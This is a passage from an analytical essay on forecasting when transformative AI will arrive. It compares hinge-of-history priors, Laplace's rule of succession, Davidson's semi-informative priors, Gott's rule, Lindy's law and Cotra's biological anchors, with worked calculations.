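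Made-up numbers can illustrate the effect of this choice. One prior gives each of a million centuries an equal chance of being the most influential. The others give the *k*th century a weight of 1/*k*² and differ in which century is counted as the first. The weights add up to π²/6, or about 1.645, so the third century has a probability of (1/9) / 1.645, or about 7%.

| Prior | Chance that it is this century | The same, if it was no earlier century |
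| --- | --- | --- |
| Even over a million centuries | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1/*k*² from industrialisation (3rd century) | 7% | 28% |
| 1/*k*² from the first civilisations (101st) | 0.006% | 1% |
| 1/*k*² from the first humans (2,001st) | 0.000015% | 0.05% |

The last column matters most to someone deciding what to do now, because they can only spend money now or later. Even the least favourable start date in that column gives a chance 500 times higher than the even prior. But the choice of start date also changes the answer by a factor of more than 500, and the mathematics doesn't determine which date is right. MacAskill made this objection to Ord. Starting at industrialisation gives a high figure largely because it assumes that only industrial centuries could have been the most influential, which is close to what is in dispute.

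MacAskill had other objections to Ord's kind of rule. If the first person who ever lived used it to estimate the chance that they were the strongest person ever, they would have to say 50%, even if they knew that billions would follow. And if there were going to be exactly three people, their chances of being the most influential would add up to only three-quarters. Ord replied that he wouldn't use the rule for superlatives like strength if the total population is fixed. He would use it if the total is radically unknown, because the first person is then much more likely to be the strongest than the thousandth, who will probably never exist. He would also use it for events that rule out later ones, such as extinction. This seems right, but a prior for extinction or lock-in isn't a prior for being the most influential time, because a century can contain the decisive event without anyone in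 it having much influence, in MacAskill's sense, over how the event turns out.

Ord also admitted a weakness that MacAskill's prior doesn't have. The simplest version of his rule gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that humanity would get through its first 2,000 centuries without such an event. A commenter suggested that the absence of such an event should shift belief towards rules with a much lower chance per century, and Ord agreed that this might weaken his case.

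Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks that most of the fishiness comes from somewhere else. If trillions upon trillions of people are going to live, it is already astonishing to be among the first hundred billion or so. About 7% of those are alive now, so being alive in the most influential century, if it is this one, is only some fifteen times more surprising than being that early, and nobody seems to demand extraordinary evidence for being early. If the coincidence bothers someone, what they should doubt is that a huge future lies ahead, or perhaps that they live in the original world and not in a simulation of it. (MacAskill's post considers simulations too, but he was reluctant to lean on them.)

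MacAskill accepts much of this. In the paper he writes that the smallness of present-day civilisation, compared with what may follow, should cause a "major update" towards the hypothesis. He prefers to treat our being early as evidence rather than include it in the prior, but both methods give the same answer if the calculation is done correctly. In the 2019 post he put the probability that this is the most influential century at between 0.1% and 1%, a range he called "very made-up and very unstable".

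The paper itself contains no such figure. Snodin's *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* criticizes MacAskill for never stating his prior or his final probability. The omission hides a tension in his argument. To get from the priors in the post, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, to between 0.1% and 1%, he needs a likelihood ratio of between 100 and 10,000. He gets it from the observations that we are early in history, live on one planet and are growing fast, which are informal considerations like the ones he compares to a single clinical trial. If they can raise the odds by a factor of 1,000, he can't rule out in advance that good arguments about AI would raise them by another factor of 50. He would have to examine those arguments, which he says is beyond the scope of the paper.

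### The argument from growing knowledge

MacAskill's second argument, which doesn't depend on a prior, is that influence has risen through history, mostly because knowledge and opportunities have grown. Both should keep growing, so people in the future, to whom we could pass our resources, will probably be more influential than we are.

MacAskill's main example is a well-educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms, that there were werewolves in Belgium and that piles of straw produced mice. This person knew nothing of most threats to humanity's survival, could have done nothing about them, and thought torture and slavery were proper. Their money would have done more good if they had passed it on to the present instead of spending it. He thinks the same is true, though less clearly, of someone in 1920 or 1970. Scientists didn't work out the idea of nuclear winter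 until the 1980s, for example. People today are presumably ignorant too. They don't know how resilient civilisation is, how to forecast more than a few years ahead, or how to weigh a tiny probability of an enormous good.

Mogensen replies that the argument rests on a distinction between direct spending and investment that MacAskill never makes clear. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more altruists as investment. But when he looks for good opportunities that people had in 1600, he mentions shaping the values of the age through religious institutions, which he seems to count as direct spending. Defining investment as anything done for the sake of a distant payoff would not help, because everything people do for the far future would then be investment, with nothing left to compare it with.

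A more damaging problem remains even if the distinction is clear. Suppose that direct spending and investing each did 1 unit of good in 1900 and each do 10 now. Influence in MacAskill's sense has risen tenfold, yet a donor has no more reason to invest than in 1900. A donor needs to know whether the gap between the two has changed, and MacAskill's history covers only direct spending.

Others doubt that influence has kept rising. Carl Shulman, a researcher whom MacAskill thanks for many of the ideas, commented under the 2019 post that the first people to work on a problem usually achieve far more than those who join a crowd. He thought 1960 may well have been a much better time than the present for one more person to work on the risks from AI and germ warfare. Alan Turing, John von Neumann and I. J. Good had already discussed the possibility of very powerful AI, and scientists already feared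 germ warfare. If Shulman is right, influence rose from 1600 to some point in the twentieth century and has fallen since.

The argument is also of limited use to forecasters, because a rise in influence up to now is about equally probable whether the hinge is in 2040 or in the year 3000. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. MacAskill can use the trend to argue that the present year is not the peak, but it barely helps to show that the peak is more than a few decades away. On the value lock-in view, the rise would also end abruptly, since people born after the lock-in could know a great deal more than we do and still be unable to change anything.

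### How unusual the present looks without AI

Holden Karnofsky has made the best-known case on the other side, in a series of essays on what he calls the most important century. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. He admits that for years he found such claims too wild to take seriously. He changed his mind because he came to think that every alternative is wild too.

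Karnofsky, in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, draws a timeline of the galaxy. No civilisation has visibly spread through the galaxy in nearly 13.8 billion years. If humans or their successors ever spread through it, they could finish in about 1.4 billion years even at the speed of a fast existing spacecraft, and he thinks that figure is probably a massive overestimate. He believes AI could allow the expansion to start this century. A more conservative reader might put the start 500 or 100,000 years away. But on a timeline one metre long, 100,000 years is about seven thousandths of a millimetre, so people today would still be living almost exactly at the beginning of the expansion.

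Avoiding this conclusion means claiming that the expansion will never happen, perhaps because interstellar settlement is impossible, nobody will want it, or humanity will destroy itself first. Karnofsky puts the combined probability of these possibilities at more than 50%. But he thinks that ruling out expansion altogether takes a good deal of confidence about the limits of technology and about what people will choose to do over an immense period.

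His other argument concerns economic growth, and MacAskill calls it the strongest reason to think the present unusually influential. Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* supposes that the world economy keeps growing by 2% a year, which is less than its recent rate:

```
doubling time at 2% a year      about 35 years
doublings in 8,200 years        8,200 / 35 = about 234
growth over that time           2^234 = about 3 × 10^70
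atoms in the galaxy             probably fewer than 10^70
```

Nobody could leave the galaxy within 8,200 years, because even light takes about 100,000 years to cross it. So every atom in the galaxy would have to support several economies the size of today's. Even with a thousand times fewer atoms, the limit would come only about 350 years sooner. The growth rate matters more. At 1% a year the limit is about 16,000 years away, and at 3.5% it is less than 5,000 years away.

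Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* addresses the objection that growth doesn't have to use more material, because people can keep finding better uses for what they have. The objection has some merit over a century or two, since a modern phone is worth far more than the same weight of sand and metal. But for growth to continue for 8,200 years, people would have to get more value out of a single atom than eight billion people now get out of everything they own and do. It is much easier to believe that growth will slow down or that something will end it.

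Growth like today's therefore takes up only a short part of any long future: 8,200 years is 82 centuries out of a million. New technologies arrive faster during such a period, so if the future depends on a particular invention, people are more likely to make it then.

MacAskill agrees with all of this, but he denies that it points to the present century. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of rapid growth should think there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within about 10,000 years of now, but that span contains a hundred centuries. He concludes that the most influential people may well live in the next few thousand years, and that we have no strong reason to think they are us. The galactic timeline is even less able to single out this century. A delay of 100,000 years is too small to see on it, but that is a thousand centuries in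 which other people might live at the most influential time.

This reply is correct, and it also shows that the two men disagree about less than it seems. A 10% chance spread evenly over a hundred centuries is 0.1% per century. Karnofsky reaches the same figure in *Forecasting transformative AI*, where he considers it reasonable to give a 10% chance to a galactic civilisation getting started within 10,000 years. So before considering AI, both men put the chance at about 0.1% per century, which is also the bottom of MacAskill's range.

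Karnofsky nevertheless gives a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century. Moving from a prior of 0.1% to 15% takes a likelihood ratio of about 180, and moving to 30% takes about 430. He accepts that he still has to justify an update this large, and he tries to do so with evidence about AI. MacAskill doubts that this kind of evidence can justify it. Their disagreement is therefore over a factor of a few hundred, which is far smaller than the factor of millions that the astronomical prior suggests.

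Karnofsky and MacAskill also mean slightly different things by the most influential time. Karnofsky means roughly the century that decides what happens to the galaxy, while MacAskill means the time when a donor's money does the most good. Mogensen thinks MacAskill's definition is unclear, but that the people MacAskill criticises are even less clear about what they mean by importance.

### What follows for the date of transformative AI

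Karnofsky keeps the arrival of transformative AI separate from what might follow it. In 2021 he gave these probabilities, treating each 1/2 as a minimum:

```
transformative AI arrives by 2100                         about 2/3
and humans soon stop being the main force in the world    2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3
and what replaces them can build a galactic civilisation
that stays stable for billions of years                   1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6
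```

The claim that AI will be transformative and the claim that this is the most influential time in history could each be true without the other. AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did and still leave later generations as free to change it again as we are. AI that doubled the rate of technological progress would meet Ord's threshold for transformative AI without necessarily locking anything in. An engineered pathogen might make this the decisive century even if AI played no part. The timing can also differ. If transformative AI came in 2110, the most influential people might be those who set the rules for it in the 2090s.

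A low probability that this century is the most influential limits the probability of transformative AI only when combined with a view about AI's effects. The chance that this century is the most influential must be at least the chance that transformative AI arrives in it, multiplied by the chance that its arrival would then settle the future in a way that people now can affect. Suppose someone accepts MacAskill's upper figure of 1%. If they think there is a 50% chance that AI would settle the future in this way, they can give its arrival this century a probability of at most 2%. If they put that chance at 2%, the limit rises to 50%.

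MacAskill similarly concludes that anyone who can't believe that people now are among the most influential ever has to reject Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account of superintelligence. But that account claims that superintelligence will come soon, that it will improve itself very quickly, and that the outcome will be permanent. The prior gives no reason to reject one of these claims rather than another.

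MacAskill objected that the arguments for lock-in used no data and generally did not extrapolate trends. This objection no longer applies to the case that AI will arrive soon, since researchers now measure how long a task AI can finish and how much it speeds up their own work, but it still applies to the case for permanence, because nobody has observed a civilisation whose values could not change. So someone persuaded by MacAskill's prior has more reason to doubt that AI will permanently determine the future than to doubt that it will arrive in the next few decades.

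Most of the other arguments about whether this is the most influential time in history are of little help in predicting when transformative AI will arrive. The number of people who might one day live around other stars is the same whether it arrives in 2030 or 2130, and Karnofsky's timeline of the galaxy is nearly the same. Rapid growth is a partial exception, because it makes every major invention more likely in the near future than it would be in a stagnant age. But the limit to growth that Karnofsky calculates is thousands of years away, which is too coarse a scale to help someone choose between 2030 and 2060.

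## What elapsed time alone can tell a forecaster

For someone forecasting the next few decades, the record of AI research is more relevant than all of human history. Researchers founded the field at a Dartmouth College workshop in 1956, with human-level machine intelligence among its central aims, and seventy years later no AI has transformed the world. Some forecasters try to estimate the probability of transformative AI from that fact alone. Others apply much the same formula to the rapid progress since about 2019 and get a very different impression of the next ten years.

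### Seventy years of failure

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, also works for something that has failed every time. Treat each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown probability *p* of success, and start by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so each failure shifts belief towards small values of *p*. Averaging over *p* gives the chance that the next *m* years will fail too:

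```
P(m more failures | n failures) = ∫(1 − p)^(n+m) dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp
                                = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

n = 70 (1956 to 2026), m = 10:    71/81 = 0.88
chance of success within ten years: 12%
```

The chance for the next year alone is 1 in 72, and another failure would lower it to 1 in 73. The chance drops because the forecaster learns from each failure that *p* is probably small. In this model *p* never changes, so the drop doesn't mean that the problem is getting harder.

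In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) made the same calculation with 64 failures and got a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. (By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost.) Six of the sixteen years in his forecast have since passed without AGI, and the rule now gives 12% for the remaining ten.

The answer depends on when the count begins. It should begin at a date when earlier failures tell us little about the chance of later success, and people can reasonably disagree about which date that is. Davidson considers the first five dates below. The last is when most people think the current era of scaling began, in which companies have trained ever larger AI systems with ever more computing power.

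| Start of the count | Failed years by 2026 | Chance within ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5000 BC, early attempts to automate work | 7,025 | 0.1% |
| 1650, philosophers try to put reasoning into symbols | 376 | 3% |
| 1945, first digital computer | 81 | 11% |
| 1956, Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 12% |
| 2000, computing power like a brain's becomes affordable | 26 | 27% |
| 2019, start of the scaling era | 7 | 56% |

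Very early start dates are misleading because they treat ancient years as equal to modern ones, as deBoer's calculation does. Davidson corrects for this by giving the years before 1956 less weight, in proportion to population, economic growth or technological progress. The seven thousand years then count as 139 to 220 trials, which raises the 0.1% to between 3% and 5%. Late start dates are harder to dismiss. Anyone who thinks no machine had a real chance until computing power was cheap enough should ignore most of the seventy years, and therefore most of the evidence that the task is hard.

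The length of a trial hardly affects the estimate today. Counting in months gives 12.5% and counting in decades gives 11%. It mattered more at the beginning. In 1956, with one-year trials, the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within the first year and 91% within ten years. With one-month trials, the ten-year figure would have been 99%. These probabilities are absurdly high for the start of an ambitious research project, and some of that optimism remains in the 12% estimate.

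Counting effort instead of time makes a large difference even now. Suppose each year of one researcher's work is a trial, and the total ever done doubles over the next ten years. Those ten years would contain as many trials as the previous seventy, and the rule would give a chance of about 50%. When Davidson changed only this, his estimate for 2036 rose from 20% to 71%.

### A less optimistic starting point

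Davidson's repair is to choose the chance of success on the first trial deliberately, instead of accepting Laplace's one half. If that chance is 1/*N*, his preferred version of the formula becomes:

```
P(m more failures | n failures) = (N + n − 1) / (N + n + m − 1)

N = 2                        Laplace's rule
N = 300, n = 64, m = 16      363/379, so 4.2% by the end of 2036, seen from 2020
N = 300, n = 70, m = 10      369/379, so 2.6% by the end of 2036, seen from now
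```

Setting *N* to 300 has the same effect as adding 298 failed years before 1956. The seventy real failures since then lower the chance for the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Davidson therefore concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against building it soon. A very low estimate must come mostly from a starting assumption that AGI would take centuries.

He gets *N* from four reference classes. The one he thinks most informative is technologies that a serious research field set out to build. He lists 11 that succeeded, in a median of 75 years. Because he picked successes, he lowers the estimate to a 25% chance within a hundred years, or a first-trial probability of 1/300. The second class gives an upper limit. If researchers are now working on ten transformative technologies, and he expects fewer than one to arrive every twenty years, the first-trial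 probability for each should be below 1/100. The third class is technologies that have transformed work and society, which are rare enough that he sets a limit of 1/130. The fourth, notable mathematical conjectures, has the best data but is the weakest analogy. Mathematicians have resolved these at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year.

Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a helpful introduction to his method, gives the central value as 4%, but that is the resulting forecast for 2036.) A commenter on LessWrong's copy of that introduction objected that AGI has no clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability. The term "first trial" is awkward, but a forecaster can instead ask how likely the project was to succeed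 within a hundred years.

The forecast also depends on what counts as a trial. Davidson counts trials by calendar year, by each 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far, or by each 1% increase in the most computing power used to develop a single AI system. He chooses the first-trial probability for researcher-years so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research, would get the same forecast as it does from calendar years. AI research has grown by about 11% a year, so it gets more trials than such a field would, and computing power has grown even faster.

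| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 25% |

These are chances of AGI by the end of 2036, as they stood in 2020. The 15% is an average over two assumptions about how much the largest training run would cost by 2036. Davidson got 11% assuming $100 million and 20% assuming $100 billion. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020. AI companies have already spent more than $100 million on a training run, so the 20% is probably the better guide to what his method implies.

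Davidson then combines the three units, adds some weight on a start in 2000 and a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and arrives at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. The first-trial probability affects this result most. The start date matters much less, unless that probability is high. His central estimate for 2100 is only 20%, and according to Epoch AI, his estimate reaches 10% in about 2044.

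One might object that the model gives 1957 a better chance of producing AGI than any later year. Davidson tested how much this matters by supposing that AGI requires several separate achievements, so that the yearly chance starts near zero, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. If both kinds of model have the same chance of success within the first hundred years, they differ by less than a factor of two after 35 years. The 4.2% estimate for 2036 rises to 5.4% with two required achievements and 6.9% with a hundred.

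More importantly, the method leaves out how capable AI has become. Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems of the time were far from AGI. Today that correction would be much smaller, and might well raise the figures instead. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky used the 8% to judge the burden of proof rather than as a forecast. He concluded that because AI research is young and investment is growing fast, nobody should be very surprised if transformative AI comes soon. His own estimate for 2036 was above 10%.

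### Gott's rule and Lindy's law

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott arrived at nearly the same formula without any trials. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, repeats Gott's account of visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Gott reasoned that he had come at no special moment, so there was a 50% chance that he was seeing the middle half of the Wall's existence. In that case it would last between another two and two-thirds years and another 24. It came down after 20. Gott published the general rule in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). It takes a few lines to derive:

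```
f = share of the total lifetime already past, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1

future / past = (1 − f) / f
future > k × past     whenever     f < 1 / (1 + k)
so P(future > k × past) = 1 / (1 + k)

95% interval: f between 1/40 and 39/40
so the future is between 1/39 and 39 times the past
```

Gott's formula, applied to the seventy-year wait for transformative AI, gives even odds that the wait will last at least another seventy years and a 12.5% chance that it will end within ten. The 95% interval for the remaining wait runs from less than two years to 2,730 years. Laplace's rule gives almost the same numbers because its formula becomes Gott's when *n* is large and *m* is *k* times *n*.

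Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports how the rule's predictions have turned out. He noted the ages of the 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day his *Nature* paper came out. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within the rule's 95% interval. Of the 312 world leaders in power that day whose outcomes he could determine, 295 (94.6%) left office within the interval.

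These are real successes, but the top of the interval is 1,521 times the bottom, so the prediction is easy to get right. In 1996 Gott predicted with 95% confidence that the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917, would not win in the next two years but would win before the year 5077. They won in 2005. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, points out that the rule gave a 10% chance of a win by then, while assuming that all thirty clubs had an equal chance each year would have given 26%. A forecaster of AI needs the rule to be right about the next ten years, which is much harder than being right about the next three thousand.

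Lindy's law, which takes its name from a New York delicatessen where comedians discussed how long careers last, is the same idea in everyday form. A book that has been in print for forty years should stay in print for about another forty. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that "about another forty" can mean two incompatible things. If it refers to the median, the law is identical to Gott's rule. If it refers to the average, the chance of surviving falls much faster:

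```
a = age now, t = a later age

median remaining life always equals a:     chance of reaching t = a/t
average remaining life always equals a:    chance of reaching t = (a/t)²
```

*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long detectable signals of alien civilisations might last, also starts from the average and derives the steeper kind of curve.

The median version has no finite average. Something that is seven years old has a 1 in 10 chance of reaching 70, a 1 in 100 chance of reaching 700, and so on. Each doubling of the period considered adds about 4.9 years to the average, so the total grows without limit. A forecaster who uses Gott's rule can therefore give a median for how long something will last, but not an expected number of years.

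Ord also explains how the chance of an ending can fall even when the thing itself hasn't changed. The longer an atom with an unknown half-life survives, the more likely it is to be a stable kind, though it doesn't become more stable as it ages. Its age is irrelevant if we already know its half-life.

### Whether the exponential will bend

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander uses Lindy's law to answer people who dismiss AI forecasts with the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that begins like an exponential and then flattens. The total number of cases in an epidemic follows one, because the disease runs out of people to infect. Alexander accepts that AI progress can't accelerate forever. His complaint is that the slogan gives no date, although people use it as if the bend were due now. United Nations demographers repeatedly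 forecast that falling birth rates were about to level off, energy forecasters did the same with the growth of solar power, and both trends carried on. (A team from Wharton made a similar forecast about AI in early 2026, just before new results overtook it.)

These cases show that people can predict the bend too early, but Alexander chose them because the forecasters were wrong, so they don't show how often that happens. He gets a number from Lindy's law, which he illustrates with geysers. If a sign says that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, a passer-by would be astonished if it erupted within the hour. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour seems quite likely. He treats AI progress the same way, as if we knew only its age. If the scaling era began in 2019, it is seven years old, and the chance that it ends within two more years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

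Alexander describes the law as saying that a process will continue "on average" for as long as it already has, but his 22% chance of an end within two years treats that length as the median. If the average remaining life were seven years, the chance would be 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, and the median would be only 2.9 more years. The difference matters to anyone using the figure, because nothing about AI shows which version is right.

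The figure also depends on when the trend started. Alexander also considers counting from 2017, which lowers it to 18%. But he says the count should start from the last time the trend changed shape, which may have been recent. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has recently been roughly twice as fast as it was up to October 2025. If that counts as a change, the present trend is about a year old, and the rule gives a two-thirds chance of another change within two years. The rule doesn't give the direction of the change, which could just as well be a further speed-up.

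Even on Alexander's own figures, Lindy's law only partly answers the sceptics. It makes an immediate end to the trend fairly unlikely, but it puts the chance of an end at 42% within five years and 59% within ten. The trend will therefore probably last long enough for a forecast that needs two more years of scaling, but probably not for one that needs ten.

### Two clocks

The seventy-year wait and the seven-year trend are like two clocks that started at different times. They give these chances:

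| Years from now | AI has become transformative (70-year wait) | Scaling is still on trend (7-year run) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3% | 78% |
| 5 | 7% | 58% |
| 10 | 12% | 41% |
| 20 | 22% | 26% |

A forecaster who considers only how long people have waited for transformative AI since 1956 will think it is probably far off, while one who considers only how long the current trend has lasted will expect several more years of rapid progress and may conclude that transformative AI is close. These estimates don't conflict, because the first is about when transformative AI will arrive and the second is about when the trend will end. The first would be the same if AI had not improved at all since 1956. The second reflects recent progress, but the trend's age can't show how much more progress transformative AI requires.

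To get a date from the trend, a forecaster has to estimate how many more years of scaling would be enough to produce transformative AI. If five years would certainly be enough, the chance of transformative AI within five years is at least 58%. If the forecaster is only half sure that five years would be enough, the chance is at least 29%, about four times the 7% from the wait. If it would take twenty years, there is only a 26% chance that scaling will continue that long without interruption. The estimate of how much scaling is needed therefore matters more than either elapsed time, and it has to come from other evidence.

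Scaling has continued for seven years and has not produced transformative AI in that time. Gott's rule therefore gives a 59% chance that the trend will end within the next ten years, and the same chance that transformative AI will arrive in that time. Both could happen, but the second figure is nearly five times what the rule gives for the same event when it is applied to the seventy-year wait. A forecaster who wants a high or low number can usually get it by choosing which period to measure.

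### People do not ask at random moments

Gott's derivation assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment. He recognises exceptions and wouldn't use his rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin. People who look at charts of AI progress don't arrive at a random moment either. Few of them would have looked in 2012, and many look now because progress has been so striking. Alexander's passer-by comes across the geyser by chance, but most people hear about AI scaling because it is in the news.

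This could make the estimated wait too long. A commenter under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argued that the number of people asking when AI will arrive is much higher towards the end of the wait. If that number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, the typical person asks one doubling before the end. If it doubled every two years, for example, the median remaining wait would be two years rather than seventy.

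That is too strong, because it assumes that interest keeps growing until transformative AI arrives. Interest in AI has collapsed before, and someone in the middle of a boom can't tell whether it is the last one. Still, the argument seems to point in the right direction, and it applies to both clocks. If people mostly notice a trend once it has become spectacular, they will tend to notice it late, so the scaling trend may also have less time left than its age suggests.

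### What the age of one thing can show

Carlton Caves, a physicist and Gott's most persistent critic, argues that the rule would fail to predict anything even if the moment of observation were random. To test it, in 1999 he listed the 24 dogs owned by members of his department and picked out the six that were more than ten years old. Gott's rule gives each of them even odds of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog that it would not live that long, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and all six dogs died before reaching twice their 1999 ages. Gott replied that the rule applies to a random dog from the list, and that the oldest dogs are special by definition.

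Both men have a point. In any large group of dogs, about half will be in the first half of their lives, and Gott's results for plays and world leaders also describe groups. But that doesn't mean a particular dog of known age has an even chance of being in the first half of its life. A forecaster of AI is like someone with one old dog, because there is a single wait and a single trend, and everyone knows roughly how long each has lasted.

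Learning the age of something, Caves argues, only rules out lifetimes shorter than that. The chances of the longer ones keep the proportions they had before:

```
S(t) = chance, judged beforehand, that the thing lasts at least t

P(future > k × past | age a) = S((1 + k) × a) / S(a)
```

This equals 1/(1 + *k*) for every age only if *S*(*t*) is proportional to 1/*t*, which amounts to assuming Lindy's law from the start. The greater chance of finding long-lasting things in progress cancels the apparent evidence from arriving at a random moment, much as in Olum's reply to the doomsday argument. Caves still thinks Gott's rule is the best bet when one can't identify any time scale for the process, so the case for applying it to AI depends on whether AI meets that condition.

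It may not be, because many processes age. Gott's rule would give a 50-year-old woman even odds of reaching 100 and a one in three chance of reaching 150. Ord finds that ageing doesn't always remove the Lindy effect. If the risk of an ending rises in proportion to age, but nobody knows how steeply, older things should still last longer. The long-run chance of survival then follows the steeper curve, which gave 40% instead of 22% for the next two years. The effect vanishes if the risk grows exponentially, as it does in old people.

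Scaling may well age in this way, because each year on trend takes several times as much computing power as the year before, and no budget can keep growing at that rate. The wait for transformative AI ages as well, because a year with more researchers and larger computers should have a better chance of success. Davidson's higher figures for researchers and computing power reflect this. Allowing for ageing, transformative AI will probably come sooner than the seventy-year wait suggests, and the scaling trend will probably end sooner than Lindy's law suggests.

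A stronger reason is that people know a good deal about how AI progress works. Caves gives the extreme example of a prisoner who knows that gas will fill the room when a timer reaches thirty minutes, and sees that it has reached twenty. Gott's rule gives a two-thirds chance that at least ten minutes remain, but the prisoner knows that exactly ten do. Gott accepts that better information should narrow a forecast. On 27 May 1993, when Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. Using the record of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295, and adding the constitutional rules narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton left after another 2,795 days. All three intervals were right, though the last only just, and it was by far the most useful.

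Alexander agrees. He writes that the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand the process behind it, and that Lindy's law is for people who don't. Forecasters understand only part of the process behind AI progress. They can work out what data centres cost and how fast companies can build them, but nobody can say with much confidence why larger models keep getting better or whether the improvement might stop.

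The elapsed-time rules are still useful for measuring how much other evidence a confident forecast needs. The trend's age alone gives a 41% chance that scaling will last another ten years, so being 95% sure of it requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 27. Being 95% sure that scaling will end within two years requires a ratio of about 66. Raising the chance of transformative AI within ten years to 50% requires a ratio of about 7 from Laplace's 12%, or about 37 from the 2.6% that Davidson's calendar-year version now gives. Evidence about what AI can already do could plausibly be that strong, and neither Laplace's rule nor Davidson's method uses it.

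## Models that derive a date from computing power

One way to estimate how much scaling transformative AI needs is to compare machines with brains. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the idea to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who estimated when computers would match the number of operations a brain performs each second. In 1988 Moravec predicted this would happen by 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg both predicted the late 2020s.

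In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could do what a brain does. Her biological anchors model gave a median date for transformative AI in the early 2050s. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander says he thinks Cotra got most of the hard parts right but that her date was still about twenty years too late.

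### From GPT-3 to a date

Cotra measured computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 of them. She then estimated how many a transformative model would need if developers trained it with 2020 algorithms. Nobody can say exactly how much computation "trained" the human brain, so she used six possible answers (Alexander counts five). Epoch AI's *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”* (2022) gives her medians and weights:

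| Anchor | What the training should resemble | Median FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with lessons of up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with lessons of up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
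| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with lessons of up to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the activity of nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10% went to the possibility that all six were much too low.

The "lessons" stand for what Cotra calls the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. The result is immediate when a model is learning to predict the next word, but it might take years when a model is learning to run a company, and every lesson would then use far more computation. Cotra considered this the largest uncertainty in her forecasting model.

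She also adjusted the biological figures by judgement. The raw figure for a human lifetime was about 10^27, but she raised it tenfold, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. For evolution, she assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm and that 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time.

The other half of the model projects how much effective compute developers will be able to afford. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines this as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. If a new algorithm needs a third as much computation to reach the same capability, a training run of 10^24 FLOP counts as 3 × 10^24. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 were roughly these:

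```
algorithms twice as efficient every 2–3 years      × 1.32 a year
price of computation halves every 2.5 years        × 1.32 a year
spending on the largest run doubles every 2 years  × 1.41 a year
effective compute                                  × 2.5 a year
```

She expected computing prices to stop falling after a millionfold drop, and assumed spending would not exceed 1% of the largest country's economic output. The forecast date is the year in which affordable effective compute reaches the requirement. The requirement is a probability distribution, so the date is too, with an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100.

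Holden Karnofsky used the model to decide which probabilities he could take seriously, not to predict the most likely year. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed that developers almost certainly wouldn't build transformative AI by the brute-force training that the model describes. His range for the probability of transformative AI by 2036 was 10% to 50%. Alexander's present median for AGI is 2034, so even this generous range now excludes some well-informed people's forecasts.

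### Adding AI that speeds up research

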